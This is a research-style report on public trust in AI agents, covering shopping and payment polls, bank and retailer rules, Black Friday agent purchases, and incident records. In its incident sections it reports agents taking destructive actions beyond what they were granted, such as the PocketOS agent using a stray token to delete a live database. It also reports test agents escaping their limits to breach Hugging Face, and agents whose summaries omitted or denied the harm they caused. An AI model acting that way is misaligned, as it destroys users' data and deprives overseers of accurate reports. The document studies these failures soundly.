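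These polls concern AI in general, not agents. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 73% a year earlier. Someone who fears losing their job may well say that AI does more harm than good without having considered whether an agent might misuse their credit card.

Growing familiarity with AI evidently did not calm the public as a whole, although familiarity should make a risk feel less unknown and more acceptable. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of its question. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use had increased while opinions had worsened.

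Using AI heavily may have made some people less worried about it. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) poll of about 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, 34% of heavy users expected AI's impact to be negative, compared with 46% of non-users. The figure for light users was 47%, so occasional use doesn't seem to make much difference. But heavy users may have liked AI more from the start.

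### What people say they would delegate

In a December 2025 YouGov survey of 1,287 Americans, 68% said they would not trust AI, even in principle, to act on their behalf unless they reviewed each action. In a separate survey four days later, 18% said they trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 53% said they did not.

People were particularly wary about their bank accounts. In a survey on financial services, YouGov found that 56% of Americans trusted AI to flag unusual transactions and 51% trusted it to compare financial products. Only 16% trusted it to move money with their approval, and 10% to make financial decisions automatically. Approval made surprisingly little difference. If people mainly feared AI acting without them, far more than 16% should have accepted transfers they could refuse. Some may have imagined software run by their bank instead of an agent they had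 chosen, and others may not have wanted AI involved with their money at all. YouGov doesn't give the survey's sample size.

In a June 2026 poll of 1,126 Americans, published in August, YouGov asked what people would let AI do without human review or oversight. Twenty-eight percent said they would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase. YouGov had asked a broader question in December, and agreeing a price is different from paying it, so this result is not evidence that resistance had weakened.

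In the same poll, 52% of people who used AI at least daily said they would let it negotiate for them, compared with 8% of those who never used it. In this respect, daily users resemble the programmers who let their agents run commands without asking. Using AI may have made people more willing to delegate, or people who were already willing may have become daily users. If use is the cause, the overall figure should rise as more people use AI every day, but YouGov would have to repeat the question to find out.

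ConsumerAffairs reports that Croud, a marketing agency, surveyed more than 2,000 Americans and found that 69% would let AI buy something without asking them to approve that transaction. Respondents were most comfortable with groceries and household essentials. This result and YouGov's 68% could both be accurate, although they look like opposites. Someone who would let an agent reorder only dishwasher tablets counts as willing in Croud's survey, and might still tell YouGov that they want to review what an AI does for them.

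Other companies with a business interest in the subject have also run surveys. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, published the card network's results in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture ran the largest survey, which the trade magazine Chain Store Age covered in *Accenture*. The research firm Forrester published its results in *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*.

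| Survey | Respondents | What the AI would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, from Forestell | US adults, May 2026, about 1,030 per brand tested | Handle payments | 23% trust it |
| Visa, from Forestell | The same survey | Handle payments, with Visa securing them | 61% trust it |
| Accenture, from Chain Store Age | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | Make the final choice within set limits, leaving the person to pay | 32% willing |
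| Accenture, from Chain Store Age | The same survey | Shop autonomously, including completing the purchase | 9% willing |
| Forrester | Online adults in the US, UK and Canada, April 2026 | Buy and pay autonomously, with spending limits and rules set in advance | About 75% uncomfortable |
| Croud, from ConsumerAffairs | More than 2,000 US consumers, 2026 | Buy something without approval of that transaction | 69% willing |

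Accenture also found that 74% of people would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something on their behalf, but only 9% would let the agent complete a purchase by itself. These results are compatible, since someone can trust an agent more than a friend without wanting to give either one a credit card.

The percentages vary too much for any one to be a good estimate of the public's willingness, but the pattern is more reliable. People readily accept advice from an agent but are less willing to let it choose within limits, and in most surveys only a minority would let it pay autonomously. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, similarly reports European research in which people were comfortable with advice but most would not give an agent control of their money.

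### Did comfort with agent purchases collapse?

Riskified, which sells fraud protection to online merchants, published two surveys that seemed to show a sharp change in opinion. In its *Global Study*, from September and October 2025, 70% of shoppers were at least somewhat comfortable with an AI agent making purchases for them. In the first quarter of 2026, Riskified (2026) found that 55% were not comfortable, and concluded that comfort appeared to be declining. Digital Transactions' *Many Consumers Say ‘No Thanks’ to Agent-Based Payments* (2026) repeated the comparison. If the other 45% were all comfortable, the share had dropped from 70% to 45% in a few months.

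But the surveys covered different countries. The first included 5,400 shoppers in nine countries, among them China, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, while the second included 2,000 shoppers in the US and UK. If the first survey had 600 people from each country, its overall figure of 70% could have come from 45% of Americans and Britons being comfortable and 77% of people in the other seven countries. In that case, opinion in the US and UK would not have changed between the surveys.

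The answers may not be comparable either. "At least somewhat comfortable" includes people with only mild confidence. Riskified's announcements don't list the answer options, so "not comfortable" might include some people who were undecided.

The two surveys seem to measure different things. The share of shoppers using AI also appeared to fall, from 73% to 61.5%, while other surveys showed AI use growing. The 73% had used AI anywhere in their shopping, whereas the 61.5% had used it to discover products or get recommendations.

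Riskified could benefit from either result. It presented the first as a sign that merchants would face new risks from a fast-growing kind of shopping, and the second as a sign that they needed to reassure nervous customers. Its products are meant to help with both. A sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, though this doesn't make the data false. Riskified could settle much of the matter by publishing the 2025 results for the US and UK separately.

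### How payment products limit an agent

Payment companies and retailers have several ways to limit what an agent can spend. Visa issues tokens, which are substitute card numbers that let an agent pay without seeing the real one. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its payment details doesn't get the customer's card number. But a token alone doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong item. Forestell writes that the vast majority of agent payment services still keep a person involved.

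OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It is a shared set of rules that lets an agent and a shop's checkout exchange order and payment details directly. The shop receives a payment token that works only for that shop and only up to a maximum amount.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, uses signed mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. A user who is present for the purchase signs the finished basket, including the price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance, such as a maximum price for a pair of shoes. The signature makes the instruction harder to alter and gives the bank and merchant evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't help much if the instruction was vague.

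Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can buy an item automatically when its price falls to a level the customer has set. According to ConsumerAffairs, it uses the customer's default card and address and gives the customer 24 hours to cancel. This resembles an allow rule in a coding agent, but it is much narrower than many rules programmers write. It covers one product at a known price, and the customer can undo the purchase.

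Target requires shoppers to confirm their purchases. Confirmation is probably more useful here than in programming, where people approve many dangerous commands, because a shopper can judge the item and the price without technical knowledge. Confirmation works less well against a fraudulent shop that looks genuine.

These protections apply only to agents that use them. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, reports in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that only 20% of agents' orders from its network of merchants went through a commerce protocol in the week of November 23, 2026. In most of the other orders, the agents presumably filled in the shop's ordinary checkout form as a person would, and a signed mandate can't limit a purchase made that way.

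### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

In Riskified's 2026 survey, 50.8% of shoppers said the AI platform should be responsible for unauthorised or mistaken purchases by AI, and 23.2% said the retailer should be. Only 18.7% would accept responsibility themselves. Forrester's respondents also expected the platform to be responsible, but they weren't confident that anyone would protect them.

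By contrast, six major American banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). The following month, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. Some customers had given agents this access while most people were telling pollsters they would not let AI move their money.

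The banks responded within weeks. Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms, though some services could still read account information (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). Bank of America said it would limit agents' access while it worked out who was liable for payments they authorised, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block the agents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the resulting rule lets outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

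In November, Citi changed its terms so that anything an outside agent does with a customer's account counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that PNC and Citizens had made similar changes and that Wells Fargo's would take effect on November 24. The message to customers is that they are "on their own", according to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026). By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks were unfairly holding customers liable (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

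The banks' rules are some evidence that they consider agents dangerous. But Albu reports that the banks also told regulators agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A bank that keeps agents out avoids some fraud and also keeps cheap deposits, so we can't tell from its rules how much it worries about either.

Retailers have mixed motives too. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Yet it offers "Buy for Me", a service in which its own AI buys products from other merchants. Amazon may trust its own agent's security more, but it also has an interest in keeping its customers away from rivals' agents.

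### What agents actually bought

The first good large-scale data on agent purchases came from the four days from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026. Stripe, whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to people's money, recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same period in 2025. Agent orders equaled one dollar in 2,000 of that total, and their share of 2026 payments was smaller if Stripe's total grew.

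*More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) similarly reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. This matches earlier polls, which found much more support for AI giving advice than for AI making payments.

Forter reported that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network over the same weekend as in the 2025 peak season, and 16 times as many as at the start of September. Both accounts can be right, because agents had been placing almost no orders before. If the orders Manic describes had grown at the same rate, agents would have placed about one order in 1.2 million the year before.

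Agents' orders averaged $218 on Forter's network, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. This suggests that people delegate more than cheap, routine purchases. However, the early users are probably unusual, and one expensive item can raise an average considerably. Forter doesn't report how many of these buyers confirmed the final price before the agent paid.

Low use may have had causes other than fear. Many shops and banks had blocked agents. The technology was also new, and Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, described agent shopping as "a three-month-old technology". In Accenture's survey, four in ten people wanted to stay involved in some part of shopping because they enjoyed it or felt an emotional connection to a brand. Forrester points out that even Apple Pay, which is fast and secure, took more than a decade to reach a quarter of the online American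 adults it surveyed.

Tedeschi also said that people who had tried agent shopping seemed to be coming back. Stripe earns money from payments, so it has reason to be optimistic. But repeat purchases would be a better measure of trust than first purchases, since many people will try something once out of curiosity. In Accenture's survey, 31% said that a successful low-risk purchase would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents, provided they had protections such as an instant override.

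### Trusting the refund instead of the agent

People can let an agent spend their money without believing that it is safe, as long as someone else covers the losses. Suppose an agent wastes the money on 2% of its $50 orders by choosing the wrong product or a fraudulent shop, for an average loss of $1 per order. A shopper who values the saved effort at 60 cents is better off shopping themselves. If the card company refunds 90% of the losses, the shopper's average loss falls to 10 cents and delegating becomes worthwhile, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes.

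In Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula, the refund reduces the shopper's perceived personal risk without changing their opinion of the agent. People already shop online this way. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so people can type their card numbers into an unfamiliar website without knowing much about its security.

Visa's survey fits this explanation. Trust rose from 23% to 61% when Visa secured the transaction, even though nothing about the AI had improved. But respondents may have expected Visa to prevent fraud as well as refund them, and the survey doesn't separate the two. Visa also tested more than one brand, but Forestell reports only Visa's result.

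Refunds for fraud would resolve only some of people's concerns. When Riskified asked shoppers in 2025 about their main worry, 32% named payment security, 26% privacy, 18% mistakes and 17% loss of control. A card company that returns stolen money can't make a leaked address private again, and it may refuse to refund a purchase the customer merely regrets.

Much therefore depends on what counts as unauthorised. If an agent buys a $900 plane ticket for the wrong month, its owner may say they never agreed to that trip, while the bank may say they did by giving the agent access. Citi's new terms adopt the bank's position for agents that use a customer's bank account. American Express has instead introduced a purchase-protection programme for agents' transactions.

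Broader protection would probably persuade more people to let agents pay, but it wouldn't reduce mistakes. It could increase them, because a shopper who expects a refund has less reason to set a careful spending limit or check the basket. Riskified, which sells merchants cover against such losses, expects many of the costs to fall on shops. A shop may never have dealt with the customer directly, and may be unable to tell whether the agent misunderstood an instruction, a thief took over the account, or the customer changed their mind.

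## Did publicised incidents make users more careful?

During 2025 and 2026, several people said that agents had destroyed their work, a loss that a refund can't restore. One of their stories drew millions of views. There is little evidence that these stories made users in general more careful, although a vivid accident can make people dread a technology they had grown used to. The clearest changes were that a hosting company made deletions easier to undo and a few individuals added their own precautions.

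### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database that PocketOS's customers relied on.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It looked for a token, a digital key that lets software use an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses, but it also gave full access to the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent used it to delete the storage volume containing the live data, which took nine seconds.

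Railway's ordinary backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), and Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete. Crane wrote his post while he still believed that three months of records might be lost, so it suggests much more lasting damage than there was.

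Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that hadn't worked, and Railway for letting a single request delete live data without confirmation. Railway accepted part of this criticism. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already create tokens with narrower access, but that the process didn't make this option obvious and the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

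The Freedom of the Press Foundation blamed the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew what the token could do, so the company didn't give the agent that access deliberately. But leaving a powerful token in a file the agent can read has the same effect as giving the agent the token.

Railway's account confirms Crane's claims about the deletion and the token's excessive access. The agent's reasons are less certain. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the safety rules it had broken, in what he calls a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. A model can generate a plausible explanation after the event that doesn't accurately describe what led to the action.

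Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour undo period, which had covered only deletions made through the website, to deletions requested by software. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose a token's access. Crane had instead wanted a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself. An undo period has the advantage of also protecting customers who approve things without reading them, or who have never heard of PocketOS, provided someone notices the deletion within two days.

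Crane advised other customers to check what their tokens could do and to keep backups elsewhere. His post describes emergency repairs and legal advice, but no new limits on PocketOS's own agents. Railway's post explaining the incident also promotes its own agent and its connection for other companies' agents.

### Losses that rest on one person's account

Outsiders can check much less in other reports. In July 2025, a startup founder reported that a coding assistant from Replit had deleted his company's live database and then tried to cover it up (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). If so, the assistant had permission to change live data, and its account of its own work was as much of a problem as the deletion. But "cover up" is the founder's interpretation, and a false report from a model may be either an attempt to conceal something or a mistake.

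In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treated the story as a serious warning, although the Reddit post had already disappeared. That post is the only source for the number of files, the time taken and the claim that the agent was responsible. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, covered the same incident two days later and suggested that Reddit users mostly blamed the developer, summing up their verdict as "a classic case of FAFO", crude slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering the consequences.

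Gil describes two similar losses from July 2026 involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The owners reported both on X. A Brazilian developer said the model had deleted an entire production database, and the investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Shumer posted a screenshot of a message from the model acknowledging "a serious local data-loss incident". The screenshot is some evidence for his account, but a log of the commands would be stronger.

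Bruno Ferreira of Tom's Hardware covered another case, in which Claude Code deleted a developer's live system along with its database and snapshots, which held two and a half years of records. Ferreira blamed the developer for not restricting the agent's permissions and for assuming that Claude would understand what a second website was for. He added that a junior administrator wouldn't have understood it either.

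### The television series that AI probably didn't delete

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. Hundreds of days of work were lost, according to Örn's summary, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it didn't know of any AI involvement.

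Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the first day. By the next day, TV4 had investigated and told Aftonbladet that the cause was "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the big problem was a backup that hadn't worked. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) and Gil report that the raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from November 22 to 2027.

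An AI agent probably did not destroy the season. TV4 specifically ruled out AI, and the only evidence against its denial comes from anonymous sources. However, TV4 isn't a neutral witness, and letting an agent into a server could itself count as a human error. Readers who saw only the first headlines may still think AI destroyed the season, so even a false story can raise perceived risk.

### What developers who knew of incidents did

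Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found, in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, that developers who had heard of publicised losses looked less closely at what they approved. They surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, recruiting 124 through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey ran for five weeks in August and September 2026, after the PocketOS story had spread. Half of the respondents used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

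Wu and colleagues asked the developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Almost two-thirds approved at least one type this way often or very often.

| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
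|---|---|
| All respondents | 130 of 203 (64%) |
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 65 of 97 (67%) |
| Knew of an incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported no incident or concern | 20 of 46 (43%) |

Careful code reviewers approved actions without close review almost as often as everyone else, and the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. Developers can reread code later, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

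The most common safeguard was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which 63% of respondents said they did. Some quick approvals are reasonable, but this safeguard doesn't protect much if the person approving isn't looking. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards to make up for it.

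Worry made little difference to how careful developers were. About 68% of the developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking personal data, and 62% about unsafe commands. Those who worried more were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from a prompt, but weren't more likely to use safeguards. Sixty-five developers had systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

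### How large was the difference?

Wu and colleagues express the gap between 70% and 43% as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of something happening in two groups. Among developers who knew of an incident or concerning practice, 103 often approved something without close review and 44 did not, which gives odds of about 2.34. In the other group, 20 did and 26 did not, which gives odds of about 0.77. The first group's odds were about three times the second's, or 3.02 by the researchers' slightly different method, but the share of developers who often approved something without close review was only about 1.6 times as large (70% against 43%).

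The researchers then adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents, and for how each developer was recruited. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76. If 43% of developers who know of no incident often approve something without close review, this ratio implies that about 68% of otherwise similar developers who know of one do so. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.32 to 5.78, or from about 50% to about 80% of developers in the same example. The association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, mainly because the comparison group had only 46 people.

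### Why would people who know the risks look less closely?

Hearing about an incident may not have caused the careless approval. Wu and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell which came first. Their question also covered more than publicised incidents. A developer who had seen an agent write a password into its code counted as aware. People who approve things without looking may run into more of these problems in their own work, so careless approval may have caused the awareness.

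Heavier use is another likely cause, because people who use agents a lot hear more stories about them and see more prompts. The adjustment should remove some of this effect. But one daily user might approve five actions a day and another 200, and the second would have far more reason to skim.

The survey also left out anyone who had stopped using agents. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 50 normally approve agents' actions without close review. If news of a deleted database persuades 30 of the other 50 to give up agents, the share who approve without close review rises to 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%, even though nobody became less careful. Departures on that scale seem unlikely when the number of users was growing quickly, but a smaller number could explain part of the gap.

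Self-reports add more uncertainty. A developer who follows security news may know what "close review" should involve and admit to falling short of it, while someone less informed may think a glance is enough. Some people also tend to rate every survey item highly. Wu and colleagues checked for this by excluding 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven types of action, and the result held.

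People may also have heard about an incident and decided that it couldn't happen to them. After the PocketOS incident, sungkhum asked on Railway's forum what the company would change, in a thread titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* One person replied that customers should be fine if they didn't leave a powerful key "in a random file like this guy did". Reddit users reacted similarly to the 48,000 files. In December 2025, tamnd posted *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter wasn't surprised, because the user had apparently turned on the bypass mode, which "does exactly what it says".

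This reasoning is sometimes sound, for instance when the reader works in a sandbox and the victim did not. But Crane was using what he considered the best model available, with written rules against destructive actions, and he might well have reasoned the same way about another founder's loss. A few forum comments can't show how common this attitude is. To find out, researchers would have to ask people why they thought an incident had happened and whether it could happen to them.

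More reassuringly, Wu and colleagues suggest that informed developers may watch the agent as it works instead of studying each request. In their survey, 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. However, only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command, compared with 65% because it had misunderstood the task.

### Looking for a change over time

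July 21, 2026, seems a good date for comparing what people did before and after a publicised incident. On that day, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got past their limits and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents over the following two weeks, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

On August 7, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would use auto mode by default on several plans. The timing doesn't show that the industry ignored the July disclosures. Anthropic had already offered auto mode for months, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have made the change sooner, or with weaker checks, without those disclosures. It could also have seen auto mode as a precaution for users who had turned off all checks. A vendor's decision is also little evidence of whether its users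 had become more careful.

Those users also had some reason to think the incident didn't apply to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the models were running without the same kind of safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. A programmer could take the incident seriously as a sign of what future models might do and still see no reason to change how they approve edits to a website. OpenAI did respond, with closer monitoring of the agents it tests.

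An incident may have had an effect even if permissive behaviour kept rising. In June, the share of Claude Code users who had written their own allow rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. If the July news had cut that growth in half, the share would still have been five points higher ten weeks later. Someone comparing only the starting and ending shares would conclude that users hadn't cared, although the news had prevented a further five-point rise.

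Little public evidence compares how careful users were before and after the incidents. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026. The Replit story evidently didn't stop agents from spreading. But the second survey was smaller, it came before most of the 2026 incidents, and the number of people using agents doesn't show how carefully they use them. The Verge joked that after PocketOS got its data back, "everyone is vibe coding once again", meaning that people had gone back to letting AI write software without paying much attention to the code. That may be true, but the joke doesn't measure how users behaved.

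Public opinion is also hard to link to a particular incident. YouGov's June 2026 poll asked Americans what they would let AI do without human review, and repeating the questions after July would have provided a useful comparison. Even then, any change could have been a reaction to other AI news, including news about jobs.

Companies' rules are also hard to trace to specific events. The LeadDev respondents who had introduced new security policies may have been responding to problems of their own. TechTarget's August article discusses how companies can limit agents' autonomy and recover from their mistakes, but it doesn't show whether companies did so. Insurance terms, such as exclusions for losses caused by agents or higher premiums when agents can reach live systems, could be better evidence because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. But insurers also raise prices because more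 customers are using agents, so a higher premium after July wouldn't necessarily be a response to the incidents.

Public settings files may be the most practical place to look for an effect. GitHub normally keeps a dated history of changes to each file, so researchers could use files like those UpGuard collected to count how many people added a deny rule or removed a broad allow rule in the weeks before and after Crane's post. The post had 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck, so if any story about an agent changed programmers' habits, this one should have. Researchers would have to look at short periods, because the extra alertness that Dissanayake and colleagues saw after an agent failed seemed to vanish after one trouble-free task. If reading about a stranger's loss has a similarly brief effect, a survey taken four months later would miss it.

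A few people described changing what they do. One Railway customer read Crane's post and added another backup to the standard ones. The Hacker News commenter who wasn't surprised by the wiped Mac never lets an agent delete anything on its own. A reader of Ferreira's article who had suffered a similar loss wrote a "hard stops" file listing destructive commands. Of these precautions, the extra backup depends least on the agent behaving well or the user paying attention. A list of forbidden commands works if the software enforces it, but may not if it is only text for the model to read. Crane's agent had such instructions, and by his account it deleted the database anyway.

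## How complete is the record of incidents?

Millions of people saw Crane's post about PocketOS, but most agent failures probably never become public. A failure enters the public record only after several steps, and some failures are lost at each one. The recorded incidents are useful for learning what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

### How a failure becomes public

Nadia, the invented charity worker, approved all 40 of her agent's requests. Suppose one of them deleted 300 old donor records.

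Users can report an incident only if they first notice it. The affected system may still appear to work, so they may not discover the harm until later, and the agent's own summary may not mention it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and gave current models the same tasks. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of 49.

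*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly reported failures of agents, chatbots and other AI systems. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. Such a study can't include errors that nobody ever noticed.

Next, Nadia has to connect the loss to the agent, but she might blame a colleague, the hosting company or herself instead. People also blame agents for things the agents didn't do, as probably happened with the Swedish television series. When Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI agents to check 253 reported incidents against more detailed sources, 76 needed correcting and two, including the television series, conflicted with their sources. Such checks can remove false reports, but they can't recover incidents whose victims blamed something else.

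She then has to tell someone, which would mean admitting to donors that the charity lost their details. A company in her position might also fear lawsuits. Security researchers have the opposite incentive, because publishing a flaw builds their reputation.

Some companies also disclose more than others. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026 in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases METR found in public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's own safety reports. Anthropic's agents may have behaved worse than other companies' agents, or Anthropic may have looked harder and published more of what it found. METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much more severe incidents.

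Finally, a journalist or database editor has to pick up the story. A lost season of television makes a better headline than 300 lost donor records, and both may miss a post about a loss written in Portuguese on a small forum. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of sources, but only in English, and set aside 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

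Even databases with similar aims record different incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues looked for incidents with "agent" in the title in two large repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository). They found 16 in the first and 20 in the second, but only six appeared in both.

Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. AIAAIC had six of the AI Incident Database's 16 incidents, or about 38%. If AIAAIC's 20 incidents were also 38% of all such incidents, the total would be about 53, compared with 30 in the two databases combined. The true number could be much higher, because both databases miss incidents that nobody disclosed publicly. But the databases may also give the same incident different titles, which would make the overlap look too small.

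### Why near misses disappear

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If Nadia had read the request to delete the records and refused it, she would probably have gone back to work without telling anyone, because she would have had no loss to explain. A journalist would also have had little to write about.

The Agent Incident Registry accepts failures that caused no harm, but contains very few of them. Of its 92 failures that involved no attacker, only five harmed no one. Near misses are almost certainly more common than that, since one may occur whenever a user or an automated check stops a destructive command.

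The companies' own logs are probably the best records of these events. Anthropic has published examples from its internal incident log, including the agent that deleted branches on a remote server, but outsiders can't count the incidents in the log.

Some researchers also leave out near misses on purpose. Wang, Zhu and colleagues excluded 52 candidates because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That makes sense for a study of failures, but even near misses that become public can then be left out of later research.

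### What the collections count

The largest collections cover far more than agents. AIAAIC includes controversies over any kind of algorithm, and the AI Incident Database covers harm from any kind of AI system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues kept 695 of the two collections' 3,754 combined records, using a definition of "agent" broad enough to include voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. The AI did most of the work on its own in only 242 of the 695. A check of the records their search had skipped suggests that the search missed roughly 230 relevant records.

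*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a narrower collection from the data-security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling what AI systems can access, so it benefits if companies worry about such damage. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge a similar conflict of interest.

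| Collection | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | 2,249 in June 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported harm or controversy from AI systems in use | 1,505 in June 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent failures, attacks, security flaws and demonstrations | 487, from 2022 to early September 2026 |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues | Agents' actions that caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal | 253, from January 2025 to October 2026 |
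| Cyera | Damage by agents without an attacker | 188 |
| METR | Agents acting against their users' intentions | 44 in June 2026 |

These numbers can't be added up, because the same event may appear in several collections and the collections count different things. The Agent Incident Registry counts a whole criminal campaign as one record, however many victims it had, and 18 of METR's 44 cases come from METR's own tests.

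The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm). Including hazards should help it capture some near misses, but only those reported in the news. AI writes at least some of the monitor's summaries and classifications. In the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, the AI-generated explanation attributes the breach to the system's "malfunction or misuse". Someone trying to prevent another breach would need to know which of the two caused this one.

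### Why 24% is not the risk of using an agent

In 336 of the Agent Incident Registry's 487 records, the agent was a generative AI system that took an action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. Kumar and colleagues explain that this percentage mainly reflects which kinds of events became public, so it is not an estimate of how often agents cause harm.

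| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Security flaw reported by researchers or vendors | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

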